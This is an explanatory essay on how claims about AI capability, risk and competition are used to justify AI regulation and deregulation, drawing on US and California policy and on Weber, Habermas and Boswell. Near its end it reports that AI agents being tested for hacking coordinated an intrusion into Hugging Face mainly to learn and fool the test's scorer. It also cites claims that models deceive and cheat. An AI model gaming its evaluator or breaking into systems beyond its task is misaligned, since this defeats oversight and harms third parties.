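# How claims about AI safety and capability are used to justify regulation and deregulation

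## Claims about AI and the policies they are used to support

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the set of laws, orders and agreements by which governments steer how companies build AI systems and how people use them. Arguments about it usually start from a statement about the technology: what an AI system can do, how dangerous or safe it is, or who will have the best one. Much of the recent argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop. (Laws often identify these models by the amount of computation that went into training them.)

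Most of the examples below come from the United States, partly because its AI policy has changed direction so often. In 2022 the White House published a list of protections that people should have from automated systems. In 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe development of AI, which President Donald Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier models, in September 2025. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025 and another in June 2026 that set up voluntary government testing of new models.

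### Four kinds of claim

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, or will soon be able to do. For example, Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because of "its ability to identify and exploit software security vulnerabilities". This claim alone doesn't determine what the policy should be, since a bank can use the same ability to find the holes in its own systems. Claims of great capability are also used to argue against regulation. R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* relies on a prediction that "AI systems will soon become the way we learn about the world". If so, a state that restricts the systems may also restrict what people can find out.

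A risk claim is a statement that an AI system may cause a given harm, with some likelihood and severity. California's legislators made one in the findings that open their 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025): without careful development, advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions". They introduced this claim with "there is concern that" and put no number on the likelihood. Inferring a risk from a capability requires a further claim about the world, such as that someone wants to misuse the model and the target lacks good defences. That step is easy to lose. For example, amendments to the bill folded its definition of "dangerous capabilities" into its definition of "catastrophic risk", according to a California State Assembly analysis.

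Some claims about AI risk are reports of what other people think. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, TheWrap quoted Coxon as saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is evidence about what insiders believe, but its value as evidence about the danger depends on what those beliefs are based on.

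A safety assurance is a statement that someone knows a system's risks and has them under adequate control. Developers usually give assurances about single models, but writers sometimes give one for the whole technology. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* (2026) describes AI as "a collection of specific applications already governed by existing laws", from copyright to medical regulation. This assurance seems weak, because a law on medical products doesn't necessarily control what a general-purpose model can do outside medicine. But anyone who accepts it has a reason to think new legislation is unnecessary. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) goes further and argues that "AI safety" itself is used to resist regulatory oversight.

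Lawmakers have dealt with developers' safety assurances in different ways. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It also bars all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, but exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Biden's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a category of "dual-use foundation model" for large general models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model stayed in the category even if its developer had added safeguards, so assurances about those safeguards could not remove it.

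A race claim states that a rival state or company will gain a decisive advantage if one's own side slows down. The White House's web page for its *AI Action Plan* opens with one: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." According to the next line, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. A race claim bears on regulation only when paired with a claim that rules slow a country down. Trump made that connection in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025): "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation."

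### What "safety" means

People who want AI to be safe may be worried about different things. The first principle in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a non-binding white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is protection from "unsafe or ineffective systems". Its examples include patient-care tools that proved unsafe or biased, and hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old inequities. It applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Safety in this sense depends little on capability, so even a simple scoring formula is unsafe if it wrongly denies people loans.

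California's frontier AI bills address catastrophic risks. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

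A hiring system that unfairly rejects 100,000 applicants would therefore fail the Blueprint's standard but fall outside SB 53. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) similarly pointed out that a model could count as safe under SB 1047, the earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, and unsafe under the Blueprint, or the reverse.

Another distinction is between safety and security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding *unintended* harm when nobody is attacking the system. By that definition, a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers is a security problem, whereas SB 53 covers both malicious use and malfunction. The federal government has moved towards the language of security. The Federal Register text of Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not contain the word "safety",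 although the news headline about it used the phrase "AI safety order". Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for the broadest meaning of "AI safety", under which research belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They find that many researchers would agree if asked, but in practice reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. The field's boundary affects who counts as an expert and whom politicians listen to when they discuss AI. Wang is less concerned about the ambiguity and calls safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for different communities to work together without agreeing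 on a definition. Biden's order fits this description because it covered biological weapons, workplace surveillance and discrimination.

Using "safety" loosely may help a coalition, but it makes arguments harder to check. Evidence that hiring tools discriminate doesn't show that a frontier model could cause mass casualties, and a good test result on biological weapons doesn't show that a model will treat job applicants fairly. When someone cites "safety" for or against a law, it helps to check whether the evidence concerns the harm the law addresses.

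### What governments can do

Disclosure is one of the lightest legal duties. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Audits add an outside check on what companies disclose. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, that would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

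Under licensing, a company needs official permission to release a model. Some Trump administration officials had suggested an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the June 2026 order expressly rules this out (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order instead provides for a voluntary accord in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, welcomed the order but said the government needs the power "to block the release" of unacceptably dangerous systems (Geo News, 2026, *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models*).

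Governments can also restrict trade and their own purchases. Export controls limit which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips. Procurement bans stop agencies from buying certain products. For example, a July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" models.

Other policies remove duties. Trump repealed Biden's order, but legislators often replace a rule with a weaker one. Colorado did so in May 2026, when its governor signed a notice-based substitute for the state's 2024 AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

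Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A preemption bill can leave AI developers with more duties than before or with almost none, depending on the federal duties it includes. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would also create federal duties. The rewritten version would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would remain in force.

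### Why intervention and deregulation can go together

State intervention here means any use of public power to direct AI development or use, whether through a general law or a decision about one company. Deregulation, which a government can pursue at the same time, means removing, weakening, delaying or forbidding legal duties on AI developers or users.

Trump's December 2025 order might reduce developers' duties by putting federal pressure on the states. Its stated aim is a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

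Nelson (2026), in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, concludes that the "deregulatory" label for Trump's AI policy is misleading. The abstract describes "hyper-regulation" through investment in private firms, immigration controls and research funding, with much left to executive discretion. Chip policy gives this argument some support, because the Commerce Department has made decisions about individual firms. Lau and colleagues report that it approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers for one of Nvidia's advanced chips, and that in November 2026 it put the data centre company Megaspeed and six others on its Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology.

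Nelson seems right about how much power the government is using, but the older label still has some truth, as Nelson partly concedes. The repeal of Biden's order removed federal duties for American developers that want to release a model, and Megaspeed's treatment does not restore them. It helps to ask both which duties a policy changes and for whom.

### The form of the arguments

Nearly every argument for or against an AI rule needs four premises, even if the speaker states only one of them:

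1. A factual claim. AI systems can do something, or will cause or prevent something.
2. A value judgement. The outcome matters enough to outweigh what the measure would cost.
3. A claim that the measure will work. It would bring about the good outcome, or avert the bad one, better than the alternatives.
4. A claim of authority. This particular body may impose it.

The factual claim in the December 2025 order is that the United States is in a race with adversaries. The value judgement is that it must win, even at the expense of whatever state laws protect. The order also claims that preempting state laws will work, because 50 sets of state rules hold companies back and removing them would speed companies up. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue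 from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

EPIC disputes the fourth premise. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. One could believe everything in the order about the race and still agree with him. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that at a Washington panel in December 2026, a Utah legislator, the trade group's president and Butler all accepted that AI needs greater oversight but disagreed about which government should provide it. The nation's governors have proposed that Washington oversee national and international risks and that states govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee,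 according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

An invented case shows how much a policy conclusion depends on the last three premises. Suppose tests establish that a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospital equipment, and everyone accepts the tests. One official thinks preventing a mass-casualty attack justifies long delays to useful technology. This official expects attackers to get the model on release and hospitals to need six months to repair their software. The official also thinks the national legislature has the authority to require a licence, and concludes that no one should release the model without a licence.

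A second official gives deaths caused by delay the same weight as deaths caused by an attack. This official reasons that hospitals already suffer attacks, and that with the model they would repair their systems faster than criminals could exploit them. The official also thinks a province should not use its own licensing law to control a product sold nationwide, and concludes that the national government should override that law.

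The two officials agree completely about what the model can do. More tests of the model wouldn't bring them together, though a study of how quickly hospitals repair software might help. (The third premise is usually a factual claim too, just not one about AI.)

The June 2026 order changed in a similar but milder way. An early draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, companies pushed for 14, and the final text set 30. The abilities of the model that had prompted the order did not change during those weeks, and the debate was largely about innovation and competition with China.

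### Justification and legitimation

A policy's justification consists of the reasons that would make it right, whether or not anyone accepts them. Legitimation is the process by which a decision or an authority comes to be accepted as rightful. Either can occur without the other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the June order "gets the balance right", and Google's Kent Walker called it "an important step forward". Their praise may help the order gain acceptance, but it doesn't show that 30 days is long enough to find what a model can do. In SB 53, California's legislators cited an expert report that the governor had released. The citation may have made the law easier to accept, whether or not the report's evidence supports it. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. That may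 strengthen the new Congress's claim to act on AI, but it isn't evidence about what the models can do or which rules would work.

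## Technocratic legitimation: the theory and its limits

Technocratic legitimation means justifying a political decision by presenting it as following from expert knowledge. The term applies when a decision involves a choice between values or interests, and someone who wants people to accept the decision talks as if expertise had settled that choice. It applies even if the experts are right and the speaker is sincere.

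SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Engineers can estimate how a model's abilities grow with the computation used to train it, but they can't derive the right threshold from this. Someone has to decide whether it is worse to burden harmless models with a low threshold or to miss dangerous ones with a high threshold. A legislator who said "the science requires 10^26" would be hiding that decision, which might be a preference for missing a few dangerous models over burdening every small company.

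Technocracy is rule by experts, as when officials at an independent central bank set interest rates. A president can practise technocratic legitimation without giving experts any power, for example by choosing a policy and then looking for a report to cite.

Technocratic legitimation is hard to distinguish from honest use of evidence because both involve citing experts. Someone who uses evidence honestly cites it to support a factual claim, and admits that the policy also depends on a value judgement, on whether the measure would work and on who has the authority to impose it. They would also reconsider the policy if the evidence changed. California's legislators cited an expert report in SB 53, but the citation alone doesn't show whether they were using evidence honestly or seeking technocratic legitimation.

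Propagandists use whatever wins acceptance, including fear, flattery and lies. Technocratic legitimation works only on people who respect expertise, and it can rely entirely on accurate claims. Propaganda and technocratic legitimation overlap when, for example, a ministry invents a study.

### Weber on why people obey

In the 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber gave three grounds on which people obey those who rule them. People may obey out of tradition, as they do a patriarch or a hereditary prince. They may obey because of charisma, the extraordinary personal gifts that they see in a prophet, a warlord or a great party leader. Or they may obey because they believe in legality, which Weber ties to the validity of law and to "functional competence". By competence he meant mainly the area of responsibility that the rules assign to an official, though he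 also expected officials to have expert training. Weber called these grounds "inner justifications", but his subject was legitimation, because he was explaining why people do obey, not whether they should.

Weber treats expertise as part of legal authority, not as a separate ground for legitimacy. The law creates an office, and a trained person fills it. But a government scientist who tests a new AI model may know more about it than any senator and still have no legal authority to forbid its release. Technocratic legitimation becomes tempting in such cases because people can appeal to the scientist's knowledge instead of a vote or a statute.

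### Habermas on technical and practical questions

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known account of how this came about in his 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", which he summarised the same year in a lecture, *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*. Habermas wanted to know why Marx's conditions for a revolution no longer held in rich countries, but readers don't need to be Marxists to follow most of the argument.

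Habermas starts with the liberal capitalism of the nineteenth century, when people could believe that wages and prices came from free exchanges between equals. If so, nobody ruled anybody through the economy, and political authority could rest on protecting those exchanges. Marx attacked this belief, and from the last quarter of the century governments undermined it in practice by managing the economy to prevent crises. A government that manages the economy can't present the results as the outcome of free exchange, so it needs another reason for people to accept its power. Habermas thought that tradition could no longer provide one.

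The old belief gave way to a promise that the state would keep the economy stable and growing, and would make up for its failures with secure jobs, steady incomes and a chance to get ahead through schooling. This gives politics what Habermas calls "a strangely negative character", because it aims to remove malfunctions and prevent risks rather than to realise some idea of how people should live.

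Habermas distinguishes technical questions from practical ones. Technical questions are about the best means to a given goal. Practical questions are about which norms people should live by, so "practical" here means something close to "moral" or "political". For example, a developer faces a technical question in working out how to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, but it is a practical question how much risk a city's residents should bear so that the rest of the country can have the model sooner.

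If the state's work consists of solving technical problems, public discussion seems unnecessary, because the solutions don't depend on it. Discussion may even be a nuisance, since citizens may ask who chose the goals. Habermas concludes that the new politics "requires a depoliticization of the mass of the population". Citizens still vote, but they choose between rival teams of administrators.

They still need some reason to put up with this. Habermas, following the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, argued that science and technology provide one by working as an ideology. Since the late nineteenth century, industrial research, commerce and state-funded (mainly military) research have merged into one system, and economic growth has come to depend on it. Technical progress then looks like an independent force with its own laws, and good policy looks like doing whatever progress requires. Habermas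 thought this was an illusion and that social interests still determine "the direction, the functions and the pace" of technical progress, as they always have.

Habermas considered this way of thinking, technocratic consciousness, harder to criticise than older ideologies. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, explains that it contains no picture of the good life, so critics have no promise to compare with reality, and efficiency becomes the only measure of a solution. Habermas also thought it was vulnerable, because a government that offers people income and leisure instead of a say in common decisions has little else to justify its rule once they start asking practical questions again.

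The language of an "AI race" fits this pattern well. Once a government has taken winning as the goal, it can assess each law by whether it speeds up or slows down the country's companies. People then stop discussing whether to race at all and what to give up for it. Still, Habermas was interpreting most of a century of capitalism in very general terms, and he offered no test that could have counted against his account. He also seems to assume that the experts mostly agree, but AI researchers disagree in public about how dangerous their own work is, which gives citizens a chance to join the debate.

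The philosopher Andrew Feenberg raises a different problem. If technology is simply the pursuit of given ends by efficient means, as Habermas held, then it looks neutral, and nobody can criticise the values built into a particular design. Oraldi agrees that this is a flaw but thinks it can be repaired, because Habermas's criticism of technocracy does not depend on his conflation of technology with technical reasoning. Feenberg's point matters for AI because developers decide what a model will refuse to do and testers decide which harms to look for, so they settle some practical questions long before legislators hear of them.

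### Boswell on what organisations do with research

Christina Boswell opens *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* with governments' habit of calling their policies "evidence-based", giving the British Labour government elected in 1997 as an example. Her theory is easier to check than Habermas's because it concerns single organisations rather than whole societies.

Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, distinguishes three ways an organisation may use research. In instrumental use, it draws on research to adjust its policy. In legitimising use, it wants others to see that it draws on research, because this strengthens its claim to money or to control of a policy area. In substantiating use, it seeks support for a position that it already holds and that others contest. Technocratic legitimation can take either of the last two forms, since legitimising use wins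 acceptance for an authority and substantiating use wins acceptance for a decision.

The likely use of research depends on the organisation and the dispute. An agency that outsiders judge by its results has a reason to find out what works, while one judged by its statements and decisions gains more from appearing knowledgeable. Substantiating use makes sense where a policy is contested and the opponents accept evidence as the way to settle it. A study is worth less where they think popular support should decide, as is typical in conflicts over values.

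Boswell then lists what an observer would expect to see in each case:

| | To adjust policy | To lend authority to the organisation | To support a position already taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of the research | Whatever the organisation needs to know to perform better | Only loosely related to its policy goals | The points in dispute |
| Interest among decision-makers | Strong, and they use the findings | Weak, with little contact with the researchers | Limited to choosing topics and using helpful findings |
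| Publicity | No particular interest in it | Wide | Selective, aimed at the relevant policymakers |

She applied this to the European Migration Network, which the European Commission's justice department set up in 2002, officially to improve EU migration policy by supplying research. She interviewed nine officials, collected questionnaires from ten more in the department, sat in on three meetings and read the documents. The network's first big study, on the impact of immigration on Europe's societies, was so broad and controversial that the Commission cancelled its planned launch. Another, on reception systems for asylum seekers, came out after the directive on that subject was in force. Few of the department's policy staff knew the studies existed, while the Commission was sending members of the European Parliament what one official called "nice shiny looking brochures".

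Boswell concludes that the network served mainly to lend the department authority. Senior officials later also saw it as a way to get governments used to discussing subjects they had resisted, such as migrant health workers. The case is convincing, but Boswell chose it because conditions there favoured symbolic uses of research, and she calls it a "plausibility probe" rather than a rigorous test. The evidence was also mixed, since the people who ran the network stressed its usefulness for policy and by 2006 were timing some studies to fit upcoming proposals.

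One could look for the same signs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre for AI models. If its staff choose tests to inform decisions officials face, and officials read the results even when no outsider sees them, then the tests help to adjust policy. If the government advertises the tests but no decision depends on them, they mainly lend it authority. Publicity is an unreliable sign, though, because an agency may have good reasons to keep a finding about weapons secret, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments whether or not they want publicity. A better sign may be whether officials said beforehand which test result would make them change their policy.

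### Expertise and democratic legitimacy

Citizens can also accept a decision because of how a democracy reached it. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from responding to what citizens want, usually through elections, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the European Union, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is competent, accountable, transparent and open to the people it affects.

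The EU's AI Act, which puts stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, shows how the three kinds of legitimacy differ. It has input legitimacy insofar as an elected parliament and the member states' governments adopted it. Its output legitimacy depends on whether it protects people, which Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) doubt in *The Stories We Govern By*. They argue that the Act presumes officials can identify risks in advance, although a system in a low-risk category might do harm in a setting that nobody foresaw. Its throughput legitimacy depends partly on the public consultation on the draft. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Bakiner's study of 302 responses, which found that groups framed their concerns in conflicting ways and often disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules. The consultation made these disagreements public, which has some value even if it didn't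 change the text.

Experts contribute most obviously to output legitimacy, and a body with little input legitimacy, such as the unelected European Commission, has the strongest reason to rely on them. Schmidt warns that a bad process can discredit even a popular and effective policy, but a good process can't make up for policies that fail or that citizens never wanted. If that's right, publishing a model's test results is worth doing but won't settle whether the public should accept the model's release.

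### AI safety as an epistemic community

In the early 1990s the political scientist Peter Haas argued that experts influence governments through epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a particular area. Members of such a network share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. When officials face a problem they don't understand, they turn to the network, which may then shape how the officials see their own interests. One of Haas's cases was the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

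*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI safety has grown into a community of this kind. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly for what we should do now) and the study of risks to humanity's survival. The paper examines four places where the community recruits members and produces knowledge: web forums together with career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It also describes funding in 2022 from the Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that year. Members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community has a say in policy through several kinds of institution.

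The shared values and policy goal are easy to recognise in this description, but shared standards of evidence are harder to identify. The chemists in Haas's case could measure ozone, whereas much of the AI safety argument has concerned systems that nobody had built yet, so the community had to rely on forecasts and thought experiments. It also did much of this work outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers avoided academia's drawbacks this way but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. This is a reason to check the community's claims with people who don't share its assumptions, but it isn't evidence that the claims are false, since every scientific field recruits students and awards prizes. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately exclude other communities, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than, say, the rival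 field of AI ethics.

For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers and activists. Ethics work that relied on numbers and automated tools had gained some legitimacy, while claims based on people's lived experience had not. A woman who lost her benefits because of a faulty algorithm may understand the harm better than anyone, but her account carries less weight than an engineer's fairness score. Habermas would expect this, but there is also a more innocent explanation, which is that strangers can check a number more easily than an experience. Both explanations probably apply.

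### Visions of the future

The science studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for the futures that societies hope to reach through science and technology. She defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions help make some goals seem natural, whereas an epistemic community may tell a government how to reach a goal. For example, a belief that technology leads to national greatness could explain why claims about an AI race persuade people who know nothing about AI.

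Oldenburg and Papyshev used the idea to compare three groups, choosing one text for each. The texts were *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms to marginalised communities. They examined each text's vision of the future, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science, and how much freedom it leaves people to change course. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen wants free markets and no interference, and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful technology.

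Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy on offer, and that this narrows the policies a government will consider. That conclusion seems too strong. Warning that a house will burn down unless people fetch water isn't determinism. DAIR's view that communities can reject a technology is close to the opposite of determinism, as Oldenburg and Papyshev partly acknowledge. Their better point is that the remedies differ on who should decide. MIRI's relies on central, expert-led control, Andreessen's on entrepreneurs, and DAIR's on the people whom AI affects.

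Oldenburg and Papyshev also find traces of these visions in policy. Biden's order used a computing threshold, which they read as equating scale with danger. Trump's January 2025 order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership" treated AI as a race and regulation as a possible hindrance. But a resemblance between a manifesto and an order doesn't show that one influenced the other. They say they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and suggest interviews to find out. Their evidence is also thin because they use only one text per group.

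*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts by well-known commentators on technology, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Thirteen are by AI enthusiasts, ten are by "catastrophists", five are by critics of both camps, and three present several views. Drawing on the historian Reinhart Koselleck, the paper argues that "artificial intelligence" is a mobilising concept, a word that people use both to describe a future and to bring it about.

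They find four recurring themes. Commentators compare human and machine intelligence, and speak of AI's effects on "humanity" as if everyone stood to gain or lose equally. They describe AI as acting by itself, which draws attention away from the people who build it. Many assume a particular kind of economy. They also describe change as too fast for slow democratic decisions. This last theme bears most directly on technocratic legitimation, because an emergency favours whoever seems best able to handle it, and in AI that often means the companies themselves.

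The paper tested these statements against the technical research of the time. It cited GPT-4's weakness at arithmetic and at programming problems newer than its training data, and accused company leaders of overstating the pace of progress. Models have since improved enormously, and the leaders' forecasts now look better than the paper suggested. Its complaint about certainty still partly holds, because a forecaster can be overconfident and turn out to be right, and even a correct forecast of rapid progress doesn't settle who should control it. Its complaint about urgency is weaker if events really were moving fast, since a legislature that deliberates for three years is then also making a choice by delaying.

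### Whether the theory covers deregulation

Habermas set out to explain how a state gets people to accept its management of the economy. A government that deregulates claims to be managing the economy less, so it might seem to need only the older belief that free exchange is fair to justify itself.

In AI policy, though, the usual arguments for deregulation are about growth and innovation, and economists, investors and engineers supply the authority. Habermas's lecture can accommodate this, because it describes growth as the system's most important variable and says that growth seems to depend on technological progress. Repealing a law that slows AI down looks like maintenance work to anyone who thinks this way, much as a public spending programme might have in 1968. The trade-group estimate of what preemption would save the federal government similarly makes the practical question of whether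 Washington or the states should govern AI look like one about tax revenue.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote a similar argument from Andreessen, who wants big AI companies to build "as fast and aggressively as they can" because this will maximise the benefit to society. He may be right about the total benefit, but an expert in growth has no special authority on how it should be divided or who should bear the risks.

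Some arguments for deregulation don't fit the theory. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that the knowledge in an economy is scattered among so many people that no planner can gather it, and Garibay-Petersen and colleagues see this kind of thinking behind the enthusiasts' dislike of central regulation. His argument is a reason to distrust experts who want to direct the economy, including those who favour AI companies. Someone who opposes an AI law because it restricts speech isn't relying on experts either.

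With a small amendment, the theory can cover deregulation, but only where supporters of deregulation present it as something that growth or innovation requires. The defining feature is then that someone turns a practical question into a technical one, which a government can do as easily when removing duties as when imposing them.

### Objections and replies

The theory of technocratic legitimation may be impossible to refute. A critic can say that a government is hiding behind its experts when it follows their advice, and that it is quoting them only for show when it ignores that advice. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues come close to this problem. They observe that public argument about AI has grown sharply, yet they call the way people talk about AI a "depoliticising political mechanism", which they admit sounds like an oxymoron. It's hard to see what amount of public argument would count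 against their claim.

Boswell's signs are the best reply, provided that researchers commit to them before they examine the evidence. If officials commission a test, read it closely, say little about it and then change a rule they had wanted to keep, they have used the test instrumentally, and a prediction of technocratic legitimation was wrong. Habermas's claim about citizens could also prove false, because it implies that people will stop treating such questions as theirs to decide. The exit poll found that many American voters had AI in mind when they chose a candidate in November 2026. This counts against the strong version of the theory, which holds that appeals to expertise succeed in depoliticising the public. It does not count against the modest version, which holds that particular officials present value choices as technical ones and which researchers can check statement by statement.

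Others object that the theory doesn't address whether the experts are right. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer helped governments win acceptance for a ban, and they were correct. A claim about AI can likewise be true even if it is useful to a company or a ministry. Defenders can answer that the theory is meant to explain why people accept decisions, not to test claims in chemistry or computer science. (It also leaves open when true expert claims would give anyone a right to coerce others, which philosophers such as David Estlund and Joseph Raz have studied.) Habermas offers a better answer, because his main point holds even when the experts are right. A perfect forecast of the deaths from releasing a model early and from delaying it would still not settle how to weigh them against each other.

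The theory works least well for leaders who scorn experts. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, Andreessen's manifesto treats cautious critics as "Luddites" or "communists", and a politician can win elections with the same style. Weber's concept of charisma explains the appeal of such a person better than Habermas's theory does. Other theories may also explain the policies better. Securitisation theory concerns how leaders present a rival as a threat to survival, and capture theory concerns which companies gain from the policies.

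Two replies partly answer this objection. First, Boswell's theory already implies that leaders will cite research less where they expect popular support to settle a dispute, so their scorn for experts is consistent with it. Second, leaders who dismiss one group of experts often depend on another. The Trump administration, for example, kept the government's testing centre, and its June 2026 order relies on technical staff to examine new models. The second reply can be taken too far, since almost any admired person can pass for an expert on something. It seems reasonable to count an appeal as technocratic only if it rests on what someone supposedly knows about the subject. Citing an investor's forecast of AI's effect on productivity would then count, but citing the investor's fame or fortune would not.

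## The argument from AI risk to state intervention

The main argument for regulating frontier AI gets much of its evidence from experts, but anyone can check its steps without deferring to them:

1. Frontier models have dangerous capabilities, or soon will.
2. Developers would not bear the full cost of the harm.
3. Competition stops developers from slowing down alone.
4. The state can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.
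5. So the state should act.

Government intervention could mean anything from asking a company for a report to forbidding it to train a model. Stricter measures need stronger premises, particularly about how likely the harm is and how well officials can prevent it. The argument also doesn't establish which government should act, so it can't settle the dispute between the federal government and the states.

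*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, set out an early version of this argument. It argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once people are using a model, and that models can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and raised the option of licences. Most of the paper was about what future models might do, but people who make the argument now can also point to things that models have done.

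### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for state intervention at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Pacing does not require a halt, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

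The first essay proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to do this whether or not its rivals did. Amodei also wanted democratic governments and companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. The second essay outlined a law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing, accept embedded evaluators, and wait before using a new model to build better ones. They would also have to improve safety before their models passed certain levels of capability. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

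Amodei thinks proposals for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. He believes even an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

### Dangerous capabilities

Amodei's main evidence is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that around 1,200 agents found each other on a message board and that 700 of them coordinated the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked and how to fool it.

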